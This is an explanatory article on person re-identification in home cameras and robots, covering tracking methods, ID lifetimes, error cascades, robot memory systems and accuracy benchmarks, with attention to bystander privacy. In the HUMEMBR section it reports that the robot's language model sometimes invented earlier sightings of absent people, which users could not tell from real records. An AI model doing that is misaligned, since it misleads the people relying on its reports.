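# Person re-identification in home and ambient sensing: privacy and surveillance risks

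## What is person re-identification, and what does a home system record about a person?

Person re-identification, or re-ID, means deciding whether two sightings, at different times or from different sensors, show the same person. It doesn't require knowing who that person is. Researchers have worked on the problem mainly for networks of surveillance cameras, and companies now offer re-ID for home cameras. *Multi-Camera Re-Identification solves notification overload* (2026), an announcement by Plumerai, a firm that licenses recognition software for cameras, describes a gardener mowing a lawn who sets off 34 phone alerts in less than an hour because the camera sends a new alert each time it detects a person. Re-ID combines these alerts into one event by recognizing the same gardener in each sighting. Plumerai says most home videos don't show a face, so the software usually has to compare clothing,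 hairstyle and posture instead.

*Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016) traces the idea to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who wrote in 1961 that to re-identify a thing is to identify it as "the same particular as one encountered on a previous occasion". Plantinga meant meeting one thing twice, as opposed to meeting two things that look alike. Software has to infer from appearance that two sightings are of the same person, so it can easily confuse two couriers in the same uniform. As far as Zheng and colleagues know, the term entered computer vision with *Keeping Track of Humans* (Zajdel, Zivkovic and Kröse, 2005), which describes an indoor robot with a colour camera that had to keep track of people who left its view and came back. Most later work moved to surveillance cameras in public places, but the definition in *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye,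 Shen and colleagues, 2020) still applies in a home, because the second sighting may come from another camera or from the same one at another time.

Re-ID is easy to confuse with detection and face recognition. Detection establishes only that someone is there. A detector alone would find a person in every frame of the mowing video but could not link the person in one frame to the person in another. Face recognition, in its familiar form, compares a face with stored, named faces to identify the person by name, for example as Anna.

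Face recognition and re-ID overlap, however. Plumerai's face product can also group unknown faces automatically, before anyone supplies a name. Re-ID records can also be tied to a known person. Plumerai lets camera makers combine re-ID with face identification when a face is visible, and Intel's *Scene Controller Data Formats*, the documentation for software that merges detections from several cameras, provides for badge readers that attach a staff number to a moving figure. An unnamed record can therefore be identified later, because a name given to one sighting applies to every sighting linked to it.

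Privacy researchers use "re-identification" to mean putting names back on records from which someone had removed them, whereas person re-ID links one sighting of a person to another. Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, describe attacks of the first kind on data that agencies had released as safe. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) distinguishes them in a footnote. Someone could still put names to the results of person re-ID, for instance by comparing a nameless history of arrivals at one house with a cleaning agency's rota.

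### One record, field by field

Here is what a camera system might store about the gardener at a single moment. The values are invented, but the fields have counterparts in the formats that Intel and Plumerai document and in NVIDIA's *Protobuf Schema*, a similar specification. Only Plumerai's format is written for home cameras. Intel's sample scene is named "Queuing", and NVIDIA's schema has a field for counting pallets.

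| Field | Invented value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 June 2026, 10:42:07 | Puts sightings in order and gives their length |
| Camera | Front garden | Gives the place |
| Bounding box | left 0.41, top 0.22, right 0.53, bottom 0.81 | Marks where in the picture the person is |
| Track number | 7731 | Joins this box to the boxes just before and after it |
| Appearance vector | 0.021, −0.113, 0.064, … (256 numbers) | Allows comparison with other sightings |
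| Person ID | P-0192 | Collects every track that the software attributes to this person |

The box is a rectangle that the detector draws around the person. Its four coordinates are fractions of the picture's height and width, from 0 to 1, measured from the top left corner. The software uses them to crop the picture for closer analysis, and can also use them to check simple behaviour, such as whether the person has moved or entered a zone the owner marked out.

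A track is the series of boxes that a tracker joins, frame by frame, as one continuous movement in one camera's view. The appearance vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the cut-out picture. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. No single number stands for a feature such as green overalls, so the software has to compare whole lists to find a likeness.

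Suppose the gardener goes behind the house and reappears eleven minutes later. The new record has a different time and box, and a new track number because the tracker lost sight of the gardener and had to start again. The vector is close to the earlier one but not identical, since the light and angle have changed. Only the person ID stays the same, because the two vectors were close enough for the software to match them. That ID links records of single moments into a detailed history. The camera in Intel's sample reports about ten times a second, so a minute in view can produce some 600 records.

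Systems record a person's ID in different ways. Nokia describes a single "global ID" that stays with a person no matter which camera captures them. Intel's software gives each figure an ID, and when it later recognises somebody, it can log their earlier IDs, each with a time and a similarity score. Plumerai's programming interface has no person ID, but a camera maker can submit a track number and get back a list of the other track numbers that belong to the same person. The result is the same in practice, so anyone checking whether a product "assigns IDs to people" should look for such lists as well as for a person ID column.

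To recognise someone, the software compares a new vector with the gallery, the stored set of vectors grouped by person ID. Academic work mostly treats re-ID as a search through this gallery. *Evolution of ReID* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a system that takes a query picture and ranks the gallery pictures by how closely they resemble it. Ye and colleagues note that most such research assumes the person is already in the gallery, but that assumption often fails at a front door. Plumerai's *Making Multi-Camera ReID work when mistakes cascade* (2026) describes software that decides whether each new observation of adequate quality shows a known person or someone new. If the person is new, the software creates an entry for them. Neither the owner nor the visitor has to tag or scan anyone, so a courier can get an ID just by walking up the path.

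Real records can hold many more than six fields. Intel's sample message includes a guess at the person's age (39) and gender (male, with 98% confidence), along with the positions of the nose, eyes and shoulders. Its merged output adds the person's position on the floor in metres, their speed, and how long they have stayed in a marked area. NVIDIA's schema has fields for gaze and lip movement, though they are empty in its examples, and a separate "Behavior" record that combines sightings into a path with a start, an end and a distance travelled. A camera maker can leave out most of this data, and all of it can be stored without keeping the video.

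### How long an ID lasts

What a person ID reveals depends heavily on its lifetime. Say the gardener comes every Tuesday.

An ID that lasts for one track ends when a gardener leaves the camera's view. A morning's work then produces dozens of fragments, and the ID numbers alone don't show whether they belong to one person or several. An ID that lasts for one visit joins the fragments into a record of the gardener's arrival, work on each side of the house and departure, but the gardener counts as a new person the next Tuesday. An ID that lasts indefinitely links the Tuesday visits, so the owner can see which weeks the gardener missed and whether the mornings are getting shorter, even though the system hasn't recorded a name.

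Plumerai's product falls in the middle of this range. It links sightings across minutes or hours, depending on configuration, and the company lists next-day recognition as out of scope. Intel's *Object Tracking* documents a setting for how many frames an ended track stays in the gallery, so that a returning person can get their old number back. The default is zero, which turns the function off. At ten frames a second, a value of 36,000 would keep a track for an hour and 864,000 for a day.

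Plumerai writes on the same page that its descriptions of people are discarded after use and that they "can be" discarded. The difference matters because the camera maker stores them. Plumerai's instructions tell the maker to save the re-ID data when a camera shuts down and load it again at the next start. The data takes up about 5 KiB per person, so a thousand people would fit into the space of one phone photograph, and nobody needs to delete it to save on storage costs. Plumerai also recommends storing track numbers in the database of detections, so that matching entries can be merged. If a maker writes the merged result into its event log, the link between the gardener's sightings will remain after the vectors that produced it are deleted.

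How long a system stores an ID is also separate from how long it can keep recognising the person, so a promise about one doesn't settle the other. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish short-term re-ID, which assumes that people's appearance stays the same, from long-term re-ID, which has to cope with changed clothes. A short-term system might keep the gardener's ID for years without adding to it after the first day, but that day's history would still be readable. A long-term system might delete everything at midnight.

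### Which systems, and which people

Video doorbells and indoor cameras are the most familiar devices that might use re-identification. Household robots need it to find the resident they assist after losing sight of them. In care monitoring, where sensors watch over an older or ill person at home, an alert about a fall or a missed meal is of little use if the system has confused the patient with the visiting carer. Smart glasses and other wearable cameras move with the wearer, so they may record the same stranger in a shop and later on a train. Intel's system also accepts detections from depth sensors, laser scanners (LiDAR) and radar in the same message format that it uses for cameras, so it can assign a person in a room a position, a track and an ID without a conventional camera.

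The owner buys the device, decides where it points and sees what it produces. Other residents live with it and may or may not have a login. A bystander is anyone the device senses who neither owns it nor set it up, such as a visitor, carer, cleaner, courier or neighbour. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 papers, concludes that household members can also be bystanders, for example flatmates without access to the controls or teenagers whose parents follow their movements through a smart lock. *Comparing Nannies’ and Parents’ Privacy Threat Models* (2025) instead reserves "bystander" for people outside the household and calls residents with less control secondary users. It adds that people in any of these groups may become targets of surveillance.

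Two other parties are involved, though they seldom enter the house. The manufacturer, its software suppliers and the operator of its cloud service determine what the record contains and how long it can last. Researchers and engineers need pictures of people to train the networks, with labels showing which pictures are of the same person. Someone therefore had to link pictures of other people by hand before any camera could link its sightings of the gardener.

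People mostly want re-ID for ordinary reasons. Plumerai calls excess alerts the chief annoyance of home camera users and the main reason many of them stop at one camera. It gives no figures for this and sells the remedy, but the complaint is easy to understand if a camera sends 34 alerts about a lawnmower. Linking sightings of the same person reduces these alerts. It also lets an owner watch a visit as one continuous clip, or learn that the person who was outside a minute ago is now indoors. Plumerai advertises the same linking to business customers as a search tool, in which an operator clicks on a person and gets every other clip of them from all cameras.

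In response to privacy concerns, Plumerai says its software suits places that restrict face recognition because it uses ordinary appearance, not facial features, and keeps the data only briefly. *Privacy-Enhancing Person Re-identification Framework*, by Kansal, Wong and Kankanhalli, defines re-ID much as Plumerai would, as matching people "without identity inference", but argues that re-ID vectors can carry gender, body size and enough detail to identify someone.

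The people in front of the cameras tend to have a more basic objection, that they have no say. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK whose employers had cameras or speakers with AI functions. All 18 were concerned about what the cameras collected, though some also saw advantages, such as footage that could settle a dispute in the worker's favour. One worker had come across data that a predecessor had left in the household's devices and asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" The same worry would apply to a person ID with no expiry date. The study covers smart cameras and speakers in general and relies on workers' reports, without an inspection of the devices, so it can't show how often re-ID in particular causes such trouble. Saqib and colleagues found the same conflict in the wider literature,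 where a bystander may want the data deleted after a short time and the owner may want to look it up later.

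## How does a system link sightings across frames, cameras and days?

An owner who looks up last Tuesday's gardener relies on links the software made while the gardener was at work. Within one camera's view, the software links the boxes it draws around a person from frame to frame, mostly by position. To carry an ID across a gap or to another camera, it compares appearance, but that comparison builds on the frame-to-frame links, including any mistakes in them.

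### Joining boxes into a track

The detector, a neural network, gives each box a confidence score. It often returns several boxes for one person, so when boxes overlap heavily, the software keeps only the one with the highest score. If the detector misses someone, the later steps have no box for that person. A box that contains two people does more harm, because every later step treats them as one person.

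Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, take as their starting point SORT, a simple tracker that ignores appearance altogether. For each track, a formula known as a Kalman filter predicts where the person's box should be in the new frame. It assumes that the person keeps moving at the same speed, and it corrects its estimate once a real box arrives. The tracker then measures how well each predicted box fits each detected one, using intersection over union (IoU):

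IoU = area(P ∩ D) / area(P ∪ D)

P is the predicted box and D the detected one. P ∩ D is the area that both boxes cover, and P ∪ D is the area that at least one of them covers. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The gardener's box in the sample record stretched from 0.41 to 0.53 across the picture. If the next one stretches from 0.43 to 0.55 at the same height, the two share 0.10 of a combined width of 0.14, which gives an IoU of 0.71. If a filter had predicted the step to the right, the IoU of its predicted box and the detected one would be close to 1.

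When several people are in view, the tracker has to match boxes to tracks. Suppose track 1 overlaps box *a* by 0.6 and box *b* by 0.5, while track 2 overlaps box *a* by 0.5 and doesn't overlap box *b*. If the tracker matched the pair with the most overlap first, track 1 would get box *a* and track 2 would get nothing. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall set of pairs, gives box *b* to track 1 and box *a* to track 2, so both tracks continue.

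When a box with a high confidence score matches no existing track, the tracker starts a provisional track. It confirms the track only after several frames, so that one false detection of a coat on a hook isn't counted as a visitor. If a track gets no matching box, the tracker keeps it open for a set number of frames in case the person reappears, and then ends it.

Position is an unreliable way to link sightings when people pass behind each other. Wenninger and Skantze (2026), in *Face versus Body Tracking for Human–Robot Interaction*, filmed people around a talking robot head in an office and examined when the tracker changed someone's ID number. In a "U-turn", a person walks behind someone else, turns round while hidden and comes out on the side where they went in. The tracker had predicted that the person would come out on the other side, so it relabelled person 25 as person 27. In an "ID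 takeover", someone walks in front of a person in the background, their bounding boxes overlap, and the tracker gives the passer-by the other person's number.

Better detection hardly helped. When Wenninger and Skantze replaced the detector's boxes with hand-corrected ones, the number of switches fell from 78 to 71. With the ordinary detector, it fell to 40 when they both kept lost tracks in memory longer and used a body re-ID network. These results come from twenty recordings in one office, so they don't establish how often switches happen in a family hallway, but people pass in front of each other there too.

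A tracker can use appearance by adding a weighted appearance distance to the position distance, or by taking the smaller of the two. Wenninger and Skantze also removed the rule that a match must be nearby, so that the tracker could match a person by strong likeness even when it had predicted the wrong position. It was then re-identifying people within a single camera's view.

### Turning a picture into a vector

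A second neural network computes the appearance vector from the cut-out picture. In *Persistent Identity in Person Tracking*, Siv, Mancas and Gosselin (2026) use a network that turns a 128-by-256-pixel picture into a vector of 1,280 numbers.

Engineers often train such networks on sets of three pictures. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, set out the method. For one set of three, the loss, meaning the error score that training tries to reduce, is

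L = max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

Here *a* is the anchor, a picture of some person. The positive, *p*, is another picture of the same person, and the negative, *n*, is a picture of somebody else. The function *d* gives the distance between the vectors of two pictures, and *m* is the margin, which is how much farther from the anchor the negative should be than the positive. If the negative is already at least that much farther away, the loss is 0 and the network doesn't change. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (2019) uses a margin of 0.3. With distances of 0.3 to the positive and 0.5 to the negative, the loss is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so training would still adjust the network to push the negative away.

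Distances of 1.3 and 1.5 also give a loss of 0.1, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. That is enough for a search that ranks the gallery from most to least similar. But a home system needs a fixed cut-off to decide whether a visitor is new, and triplet loss alone doesn't guarantee that one cut-off will work for everyone. *Bag of Tricks* therefore adds a second loss that pulls all pictures of a person towards a common centre.

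The choice of training pictures matters a great deal because, as Hermans and colleagues point out, a network soon has nothing to learn from strangers in differently coloured clothes. They draw a small batch, for example four pictures each of 18 people, and compare each picture with the least similar picture of the same person and the most similar picture of someone else. The network then has to learn finer differences than the colour of a coat. But if the training pictures show each person in only one outfit, the loss does not teach the network to recognise people after they change clothes.

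### Many pictures, one description

A single vector is an unreliable basis for a decision because the gardener may be blurred, bent over or half behind a hedge. Plumerai describes two filters that it applies before storing a vector. The first rejects poor vectors, judging quality partly from information that the company trained its network to include in the vector itself. The second rejects vectors that are too similar to those already stored. Fifty consecutive frames of the gardener's back share the same light and angle, so averaging their vectors would reproduce whatever was peculiar about that moment.

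Yang and colleagues describe another way to combine vectors, a running average in which each new vector counts for 10% and the old average for 90%. The average adapts to changes in light and posture, but older vectors soon count for little. If a track switches to another person, about 90% of the average comes from the new person after 22 frames, or just over two seconds at ten frames a second.

Siv and colleagues keep up to nine vectors per person instead of averaging them, with three each from the beginning, the middle and the most recent part of the record. They score a new sighting by its best match among these vectors. *Does Appearance Help?* (2026), a study of pedestrian tracking, also matches against several records per person, which makes it easier to recognise somebody from a new angle. Separate vectors can represent a front view and a back view that have little in common.

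### Known or new

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The vectors *u* and *v* each have *n* numbers, and u₁ is the first number in *u*. The top line multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results. ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. Most systems first scale every vector to length 1, which leaves only the top line to calculate. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 − 2 × cos(u, v), so a smaller distance always means a higher similarity.

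In a simplified example, a system represents each sighting as a vector of two numbers. Its gallery stores the gardener as A = (0.8, 0.6) and a courier as B = (0, 1), and the threshold for a match is 0.9. The gardener then comes back around the house, and the system computes the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the new sighting.

- Similarity to A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Similarity to B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

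Only A passes, so the system adds the sighting to the gardener's record. After lunch the gardener returns in different clothes, and the vector is now (−0.6, 0.8).

- Similarity to A: −0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0
- Similarity to B: −0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

Neither score passes the threshold, so the software opens a new entry, C, and now counts the gardener as two people. With a threshold of 0.75, it would have added the gardener's afternoon sighting to the courier's history instead. A high threshold tends to split one person into several entries, while a low one tends to combine different people into one.

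Actual thresholds seem to be lower; Siv and colleagues, for example, use 0.70. But a threshold is only meaningful for the network that produced the vectors, so 0.70 in one product isn't necessarily laxer than 0.90 in another.

Because a threshold alone doesn't prevent close calls, Siv and colleagues also require the best match to beat the runner-up by at least 0.05. A person who matches nobody gets a temporary label at first. After three consecutive suitable observations that resemble each other, the software gives the person a lasting ID and keeps their earlier history. At 25 frames a second, three frames take about an eighth of a second.

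On six sports clips, Siv and colleagues compared these rules with a version that had no runner-up margin and assigned people differently. About 67% of sightings got a correct lasting label in both versions. With the stricter rules, the number of sightings with a wrong lasting label fell from 8,121 to 3,793 out of 36,860, mainly because more were left without one. Both versions used human-supplied boxes, so the figures don't carry over to a doorbell, but they show that a system can make fewer errors by leaving some sightings unlabelled. *OmniGlimpse* (2026), a method for following a few chosen people across several camera views, also defines its task so that the answer for each person and view may be that the person is absent, hidden or too uncertain to identify.

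Some systems adjust their matching threshold during use. Rollo (2026), in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*, describes a robot that follows one person and updates both its description of them and its threshold after each successful match. The updates let it keep recognising the person as their appearance gradually changes, but a mistaken match could shift the description towards someone else.

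### Keeping the gallery in order, and sharing it

Even careful rules leave one person spread over several gallery entries, so the software later checks for entries to merge. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, describe a robot that does this after every 120 new observations. It averages the vectors in each entry, compares the entries in pairs and merges those that are similar enough. Plumerai also joins fragments and removes old entries, and calls this a core part of the system. Merging can therefore extend a person's history after they have gone home, by adding visits that the software had filed under another ID.

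Across cameras, a system has to rely almost entirely on appearance. Predicting that the gardener will be slightly further right in the next frame doesn't help locate them on the doorbell camera, unless the two views overlap and the system knows how the cameras are placed. The cameras also need a common gallery. *Multi-Camera Re-Identification*, Plumerai's product documentation, describes three ways to provide one. Cameras can exchange identity information directly, a hub in the building can coordinate them, or the data can go through a cloud service. The choice matters to visitors because it can determine whether a description made at the front door stays in the house or ends up on a company's server.

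### Why one mistake leads to others

The vendor Plumerai's account of its own pipeline gives no error rates and is useful mainly for explaining how errors spread. The company had already built face identification, and found that a mistake there usually stays isolated, because faces differ enough for the system to detect and correct it. Clothing and build distinguish people less clearly, so the vectors of different people overlap and a wrong link can look plausible for a long time. Plumerai says it had to roughly halve the rate at which its tracker switched identities before re-ID worked well enough.

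Such a chain can begin when the gardener and the courier cross on the path and the tracker puts both into one track. The software averages one vector from each person, A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0, 1), and scales the result to length 1, which gives about (0.45, 0.89). This mixture scores 0.894 with both A and B, just under the threshold, so the software opens a new entry, M, for a person who doesn't exist.

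Next the gardener walks past again, and the system computes the vector (0.6, 0.8). This scores 0.96 against the gardener's own entry but 0.98 against M, so the system assigns the sighting to M. The courier then returns with the vector (0.28, 0.96), which scores 0.96 against B and 0.98 against M. Sightings of both people now go into the same false record and are missing from their own. Every new vector could make M a better match for one or the other.

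Requiring the best match to beat the runner-up by 0.05 would stop this particular chain, but it would leave both sightings without a lasting ID and couldn't repair the original track. Siv and colleagues, who have no product to sell, report the same weaknesses in their design: a bad picture can contaminate the stored vectors, and a lasting ID can carry over an identity switch that the tracker made earlier.

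### One face, one name

The system gave the gardener two IDs, A and C, because the gardener changed clothes, but it can link them using the gardener's face. Suppose the camera gets a clear view of the face once in the morning and once in the afternoon. A separate face network turns each view into a vector, and the two vectors' similarity score is above the threshold for faces. The first face belongs to a track with ID A and the second to a track with ID C, so the software treats A and C as the same person and merges them.

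The system has to store the vectors of the two outfits separately, because their average, about (0.14, 0.99), would score 0.99 with the courier. With both vectors in the merged entry, the system can match either outfit. Later that afternoon the camera sees the gardener only from behind, with the vector (−0.8, 0.6). This scores 0.96 with the stored vector from after lunch, so the system adds the sighting to A without using a face.

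Now the owner opens the app, sees a picture of the visitor and types "Sam".

| Sighting on 9 June | Body vector | Face visible? | ID at first | ID after the merge | What the owner now sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42, mowing | (0.8, 0.6) | Yes | A | A | Sam |
| 10:53, back from behind the house | (0.6, 0.8) | No | A | A | Sam |
| 14:05, in other clothes | (−0.6, 0.8) | Yes | C | A | Sam |
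| 15:20, from behind | (−0.8, 0.6) | No | A | A | Sam |

The software needs to store the name only once, next to ID A, to link all four sightings to Sam. If A also included visits in April and May, the name would link those to Sam too, even if nobody had kept the footage.

Typing a name confirms who is in one picture but doesn't check the links between that picture and other sightings. If the tracker had put part of the courier's visit under A, that part would also be labelled as Sam's.

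Face recognition works better for joining records than for following someone from frame to frame. When Wenninger and Skantze added face re-ID to a face tracker, identity switches rose from 102 to 188 because people looked sideways or covered their faces with hands and phones. COOL, which uses faces more selectively, can store both face and body vectors for each person. It accepts a face match only if the score is at least 0.60 and beats the runner-up by 0.03. The match then applies to the rest of the track for up to 20 seconds, so someone who glances at the camera can still be identified after turning away.

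### From an ID to a long-term memory

*HUMEMBR* (Huber, Pelzer et al., 2026) uses face anchoring to give a robot a memory of people's routines. The system is intended for offices and households, and the team collected its data in an office with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. The robot takes two pictures a second and discards those that look almost the same as the last one it kept. It stores each remaining picture with the time, the place and an AI-generated caption.

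For each person, HUMEMBR computes a body vector and, if the face is visible, a face vector. It first groups only the sightings that include a face. It then adds a sighting from behind to the group with the most similar body vector, if the similarity passes a threshold. Because the body vector from a sighting with a face also captures that day's clothes, a robot that sees someone's face in the morning could recognise them from behind in the afternoon by the same jumper. The robot needs to see the face again to link the next day's clothes to that person.

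Over 20 days the robot gathered 31 hours of recordings and more than 13,000 pictures from 136 places. A language model answers questions by retrieving parts of this record. It can fetch every sighting of one person between two times, list everyone recorded on a given date, or request a written summary of one person's day. To answer one sample question, "When does Nemo usually arrive at work?", the model has to compare Nemo's arrivals on different days, so it depends on the links between sightings of Nemo across those days.

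The best version answered 75% of 200 test questions correctly. In a version with a different language model, removing body re-ID lowered the score from 66% to 60% overall and from 78% to 60% on questions about places, so it evidently helped a good deal in locating people. In live trials, the robot had most trouble with people who were partly hidden, facing away or badly lit. When the person it was looking for was absent, the language model sometimes invented earlier sightings of them. An owner who reads only the answer could not tell these from stored sightings.

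Huber and colleagues collected the data with consent and store pseudonymous IDs, and they say they don't support tracking people without consent. But as with Sam, a single entry would link a pseudonym to a real name.

COOL, by some of the same researchers, extends this kind of memory to belongings. To carry out a request such as "Find Simba's backpack", the robot must recognise Simba, tell backpacks apart and link the right one to Simba, so COOL gives objects lasting IDs as well. *REMIND* (Diaz-Pereda, Rodriguez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can do this for chairs, backpacks and other indoor objects using ordinary colour video, without depth measurements or the camera's position.

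COOL, by Huber and colleagues, infers who owns an object from how people interact with it. An AI model records events in which people and objects appear together, each with a person, an object, an action, a place and a time. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it or standing near it. When someone asks who owns an object, a language model uses these events to determine whether it belongs to a particular person, is shared by several people, or has an unknown owner. The database has no "owner" field to inspect or delete, and the robot can work out the answer again for as long as the events remain.

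Unlike a fixed camera, which records whoever walks past, the robot also gathers more evidence by going to where people are. A second language model determines whether to keep it in a room or move it on, based on where activity tends to happen and which rooms the robot hasn't checked lately. During a four-and-a-half-hour run in a four-room office, the robot spent more time in rooms where it had seen people active.

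COOL stores vectors and text instead of pictures, at about 11 KB per observation. The researchers note that the vectors can make people re-identifiable, so they obtained consent from everyone involved. One of the memory's tools takes a person's name and returns their latest location, and another ranks the people a named person interacts with.

Tracking who owns what depends on assigning the right IDs to people. Huber and colleagues asked COOL 30 ownership questions about three hours of sitcom footage, in which people change clothes and pass things to each other, and it got 84% right. Its score fell only to 80% when they hid half the face information, but to 50% when they systematically swapped half the identities.

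## How reliable is the link, and how long does it last?

COOL's answers became much less accurate when Huber and colleagues swapped identities in its records, so anything built on re-ID depends on how often the links are right. That accuracy depends mainly on whether people have changed clothes since the last sighting and how many people the system has to choose from. Researchers have tested the effect of clothes in detail, but mostly on datasets of a hundred people or more, far more than live in or regularly visit most homes.

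### Two scores

Suppose a gallery holds three pictures of the gardener, one of the courier and one of a neighbour. The system gets a new picture of the gardener and ranks the gallery from most to least similar: gardener, courier, gardener, neighbour, gardener. The top result is right, so the search counts as a success for rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches whose top result shows the right person.

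Mean average precision, or mAP, also depends on the correct results further down the list. At each correct result, we calculate the share of results up to that point that are correct, which here gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5. The score for this search is their average, 0.76. A second search, using a new picture of the courier, lists the gardener first and the courier second, so it fails at rank 1 and scores 1/2. Averaged over both searches, rank-1 accuracy is 50% and mAP is 63%.

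Rank-1 accuracy is suited to identifying a person, while mAP is more informative about searches for every clip of one person. Neither metric involves a threshold, so a system could score 100% on both and still be unable to detect that a visitor is new.

### Same clothes and changed clothes

When people keep the same clothes on, the best systems make few mistakes. On Market-1501, a dataset of 1,501 people and six cameras, *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% rank-1 accuracy for its model, ReID-R, and *DPM++* (2026) reports 96.1%. On MSMT17, which has 4,101 people and 15 cameras, ReID-R gets 86.8%.

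*Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes three ways to test re-identification on datasets in which people change clothes. The gallery can show each person only in the outfit from the new picture, only in other outfits, or in a mixture. Kim and Kim tested their model, Ortho-ReID, in all three ways across two datasets (*Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, 2026). PRCC has 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC has 152 people in two to 14 outfits each.

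| Dataset | Model | Clothes in the gallery | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | ReID-R | Same | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| PRCC | Ortho-ReID | Same | 100% | 99.0% |
| PRCC | Ortho-ReID | Changed | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| LTCC | Ortho-ReID | Mixed | 85.4% | 52.0% |
| LTCC | Ortho-ReID | Changed | 56.1% | 30.2% |

A model's perfect score on people in unchanged clothes is a poor guide to how well it recognises them after they change. TransReID, an older model in Kim and Kim's comparison, also gets 100% on PRCC in the same clothes, but only 46.6% in changed ones. A good score on one clothes-changing dataset doesn't carry over to another either. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) notes that SapiensID has an mAP of 72.6% on PRCC but 17.8% on LTCC. Another model, DIFFER, is worse on PRCC (64.7%) but better on LTCC (31.6%).

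Training can make re-identification less dependent on clothes. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) favour training on pictures of the same person in outfits that look as different as possible, alongside pictures of other people who look similar. They report the best results so far on four datasets in which people change clothes, but still call the problem open.

After a change of clothes, a person can still be recognised partly by their face. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, put black boxes over the faces in two clothes-changing datasets. Of the four networks they tested, all trained to recognise bodies, nearly all became less accurate. An earlier study had found that blurring faces hardly affected accuracy, but five of its six datasets had no changes of clothing. So a body re-ID network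 may make some use of faces even if the product has no face recognition feature, especially at the short range of a doorbell or hallway camera.

### Seven months in an office

The closest recent test to a home is *CHIRLA* (Dominguez-Dager, Escalona and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 22 people at a university in Alicante. Seven cameras covered three laboratories, a small office and a corridor. The researchers made ten recordings over seven months, started each at a random time of day, and told participants to change clothes between sessions. Participants otherwise moved about as they liked.

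The first results, from January 2026, come from standard re-ID networks, and the table gives the best score in each test. The November results are from the study by Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, who used SapiensID and DIFFER together. When the two models give different top results, a general-purpose AI model that can compare pictures ranks up to 16 candidates. None of the November models was trained on CHIRLA.

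| Test | Rank-1, January | SapiensID alone, November | Two models and a judge, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person leaves and comes back, same session | 65.7% | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Other cameras, same session | 56.0% | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| Other cameras, other days | 24.3% | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Same camera, other days | 18.8% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

Accuracy drops far more when matching people across days than when matching them across cameras. The two tests across days use different selections of video, so the higher score with several cameras doesn't mean that extra cameras help. But the score across days rose from 18.8% to 46.9% within a year, so any claim that re-ID can't work across days should include a date. The judge ran on two server graphics processors, which is too much hardware for a doorbell, though a cloud service could run it.

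A person could also judge which candidate is right. In the hardest test, where the two models disagreed, the candidates included the right person in 84% of cases. A homeowner who knows the people involved could probably pick out the right one in a few seconds.

### What these scores leave out

Every search in the table is for someone who is already in the gallery. CHIRLA contains unknown people for testing, but Dominguez-Dager and colleagues left them out of the first experiments because including them would require a threshold to separate known people from unknown ones. The November study also leaves them out. So neither set of results shows how often a system would mistake a first-time visitor for someone in the gallery.

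The searches also start from boxes that people checked by hand. CHIRLA tested trackers separately, using IDF1, a score from 0 to 100 for how consistently a tracker keeps the right ID on each person. The best tracker scored 42.5 over the whole test set. After someone had been out of sight for one to five seconds, the best score was 19.2.

Comparing people's appearance raised the BoT-SORT tracker's overall score from 35.3 to 42.5, but lowered its score from 33.9 to 25.9 where people had blocked one another from view. Wenninger and Skantze, by contrast, got fewer identity switches in their office when they combined body re-ID with a longer memory. The CHIRLA team used a small detector and left every tracker on its default settings, so a carefully tuned product may do better than these figures.

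Changes in lighting also cause mistakes. *Thinking Before Matching* gives an example where the lighting had changed severely and a conventional model's top result was the dark silhouette of a different person riding a bicycle. This is a single example, so it doesn't provide an error rate. Many home cameras switch to infrared at night and lose colour, which the tests above don't cover because they used colour pictures.

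### A house and a nursing home

Two older studies are useful because they took place where people live, although their software is long out of date. *A Dataset for Persistent Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking in RGB-D* (Layne, Hannuna and colleagues, 2017) describes LIMA, a dataset recorded in a house with cameras in the kitchen, hallway and living area. In 13 sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, two to four people ate, read, exercised and napped, and guests came and went. Participants changed clothes at some point, usually in the bedroom, which had no camera.

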